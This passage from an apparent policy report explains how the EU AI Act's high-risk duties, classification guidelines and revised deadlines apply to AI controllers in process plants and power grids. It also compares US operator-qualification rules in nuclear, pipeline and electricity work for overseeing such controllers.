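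*Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires the deployer, here the company that runs the plant, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The company must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If normal use may present a risk, the company must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system. Neither article sets training hours or a pass mark, so each site has to decide how to demonstrate competence, and test records are better evidence than attendance lists.

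Many of the AI systems in process plants probably fall outside these duties. The Act's critical-infrastructure category covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It doesn't list refining or chemical production. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the Commission's draft guidelines, the deployer must also be a company that its government has designated as a critical entity. Systems that only optimise performance or cost are excluded. The draft, from May 2026, includes these examples:

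| System | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| AI pressure sensor in a water network | Yes |
| Detecting anomalies in critical grid functions, such as stability or shutdown procedures | Yes |
| Warning a grid control centre of likely outages, as one of several precautions | No |
| Predicting maintenance on a gas pipeline that has independent safety systems | No |
| Forecasting electricity demand to optimise the grid | No |

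The European Commission's draft guidelines also give an example of grid anomaly detection that is not high-risk, because a human operator checks the anomalies and the system only adds information to the decision. But Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), a legal summary, reports that under the same draft, human involvement has no effect on a system's classification. A grid operator therefore can't be sure from these examples whether its own anomaly detector is high-risk. The guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, though authorities are likely to use them as a benchmark, according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026).

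A second category covers AI systems that are products under certain EU laws, or safety components of such products, where the product needs a third-party assessment. A system described as an optimiser may still fall into this category, because a safety component can be either one meant to protect people or one whose failure would endanger them. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The software counts as a safety component because its failure could cause carbon monoxide poisoning, an explosion or a fire. A controller whose failure could release hydrogen sulphide raises a similar concern, but the duties apply only if it also belongs to one of the two categories.

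The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates in July 2026. The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Sites that regularly retrain their AI controllers will need to know whether retraining counts as a significant change. For machinery, the Commission must instead write comparable AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

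Every company that uses an AI system, whatever its risk class, must already take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, taking into account their experience and how they will use the system. The Digital Omnibus weakened this duty, and the law now states that companies need not guarantee any particular level of literacy. An introductory course on AI might satisfy the duty without teaching operators how to disconnect a controller.

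### Qualification rules in three industries

Older rules on operator qualification are more specific about training and testing. The table compares the main US requirements. The electricity requirements come from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid.

| | Nuclear power | Pipelines | Electricity transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that an operator is qualified | NRC, which licenses each operator | The company, through a documented evaluation | NERC, by examination; the company also verifies ability at each task |
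| Simulation | Simulators used for the operating test must reproduce the plant's expected response | Simulator or tabletop exercise | Required for emergency training at companies that control certain critical parts of the grid |
| Repeat tests | Operating test every year | At intervals the company chooses | At least one check per task |
| When the job changes | Operators must know about design and procedure changes | The company must tell operators about changes that affect their tasks | The company must verify ability at a new or changed task within six months |

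The nuclear approach again looks like the best fit for a learned controller that could cause serious harm, because its yearly test uses a simulator that behaves like the plant, but it is also the most expensive. A tabletop exercise, which the pipeline rules allow, can teach an operator to reason about a frozen analyser, but it can't test whether the operator would notice one on a busy screen. The six months allowed by the electricity rules may suit a revised switching procedure but are far too long for a model update, since a new weakness can appear on the first night.

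Companies can bring AI faults under the existing pipeline and electricity rules. Pipeline operators must be able to recognise and react to abnormal operating conditions, and each company identifies those conditions itself. If a company lists "controller acting on a frozen reading", its evaluations must cover that fault. A grid company can add "disconnect the AI system and run on the fallback" to its list of reliability-related tasks, and must then verify that each operator assigned to the task can do it.
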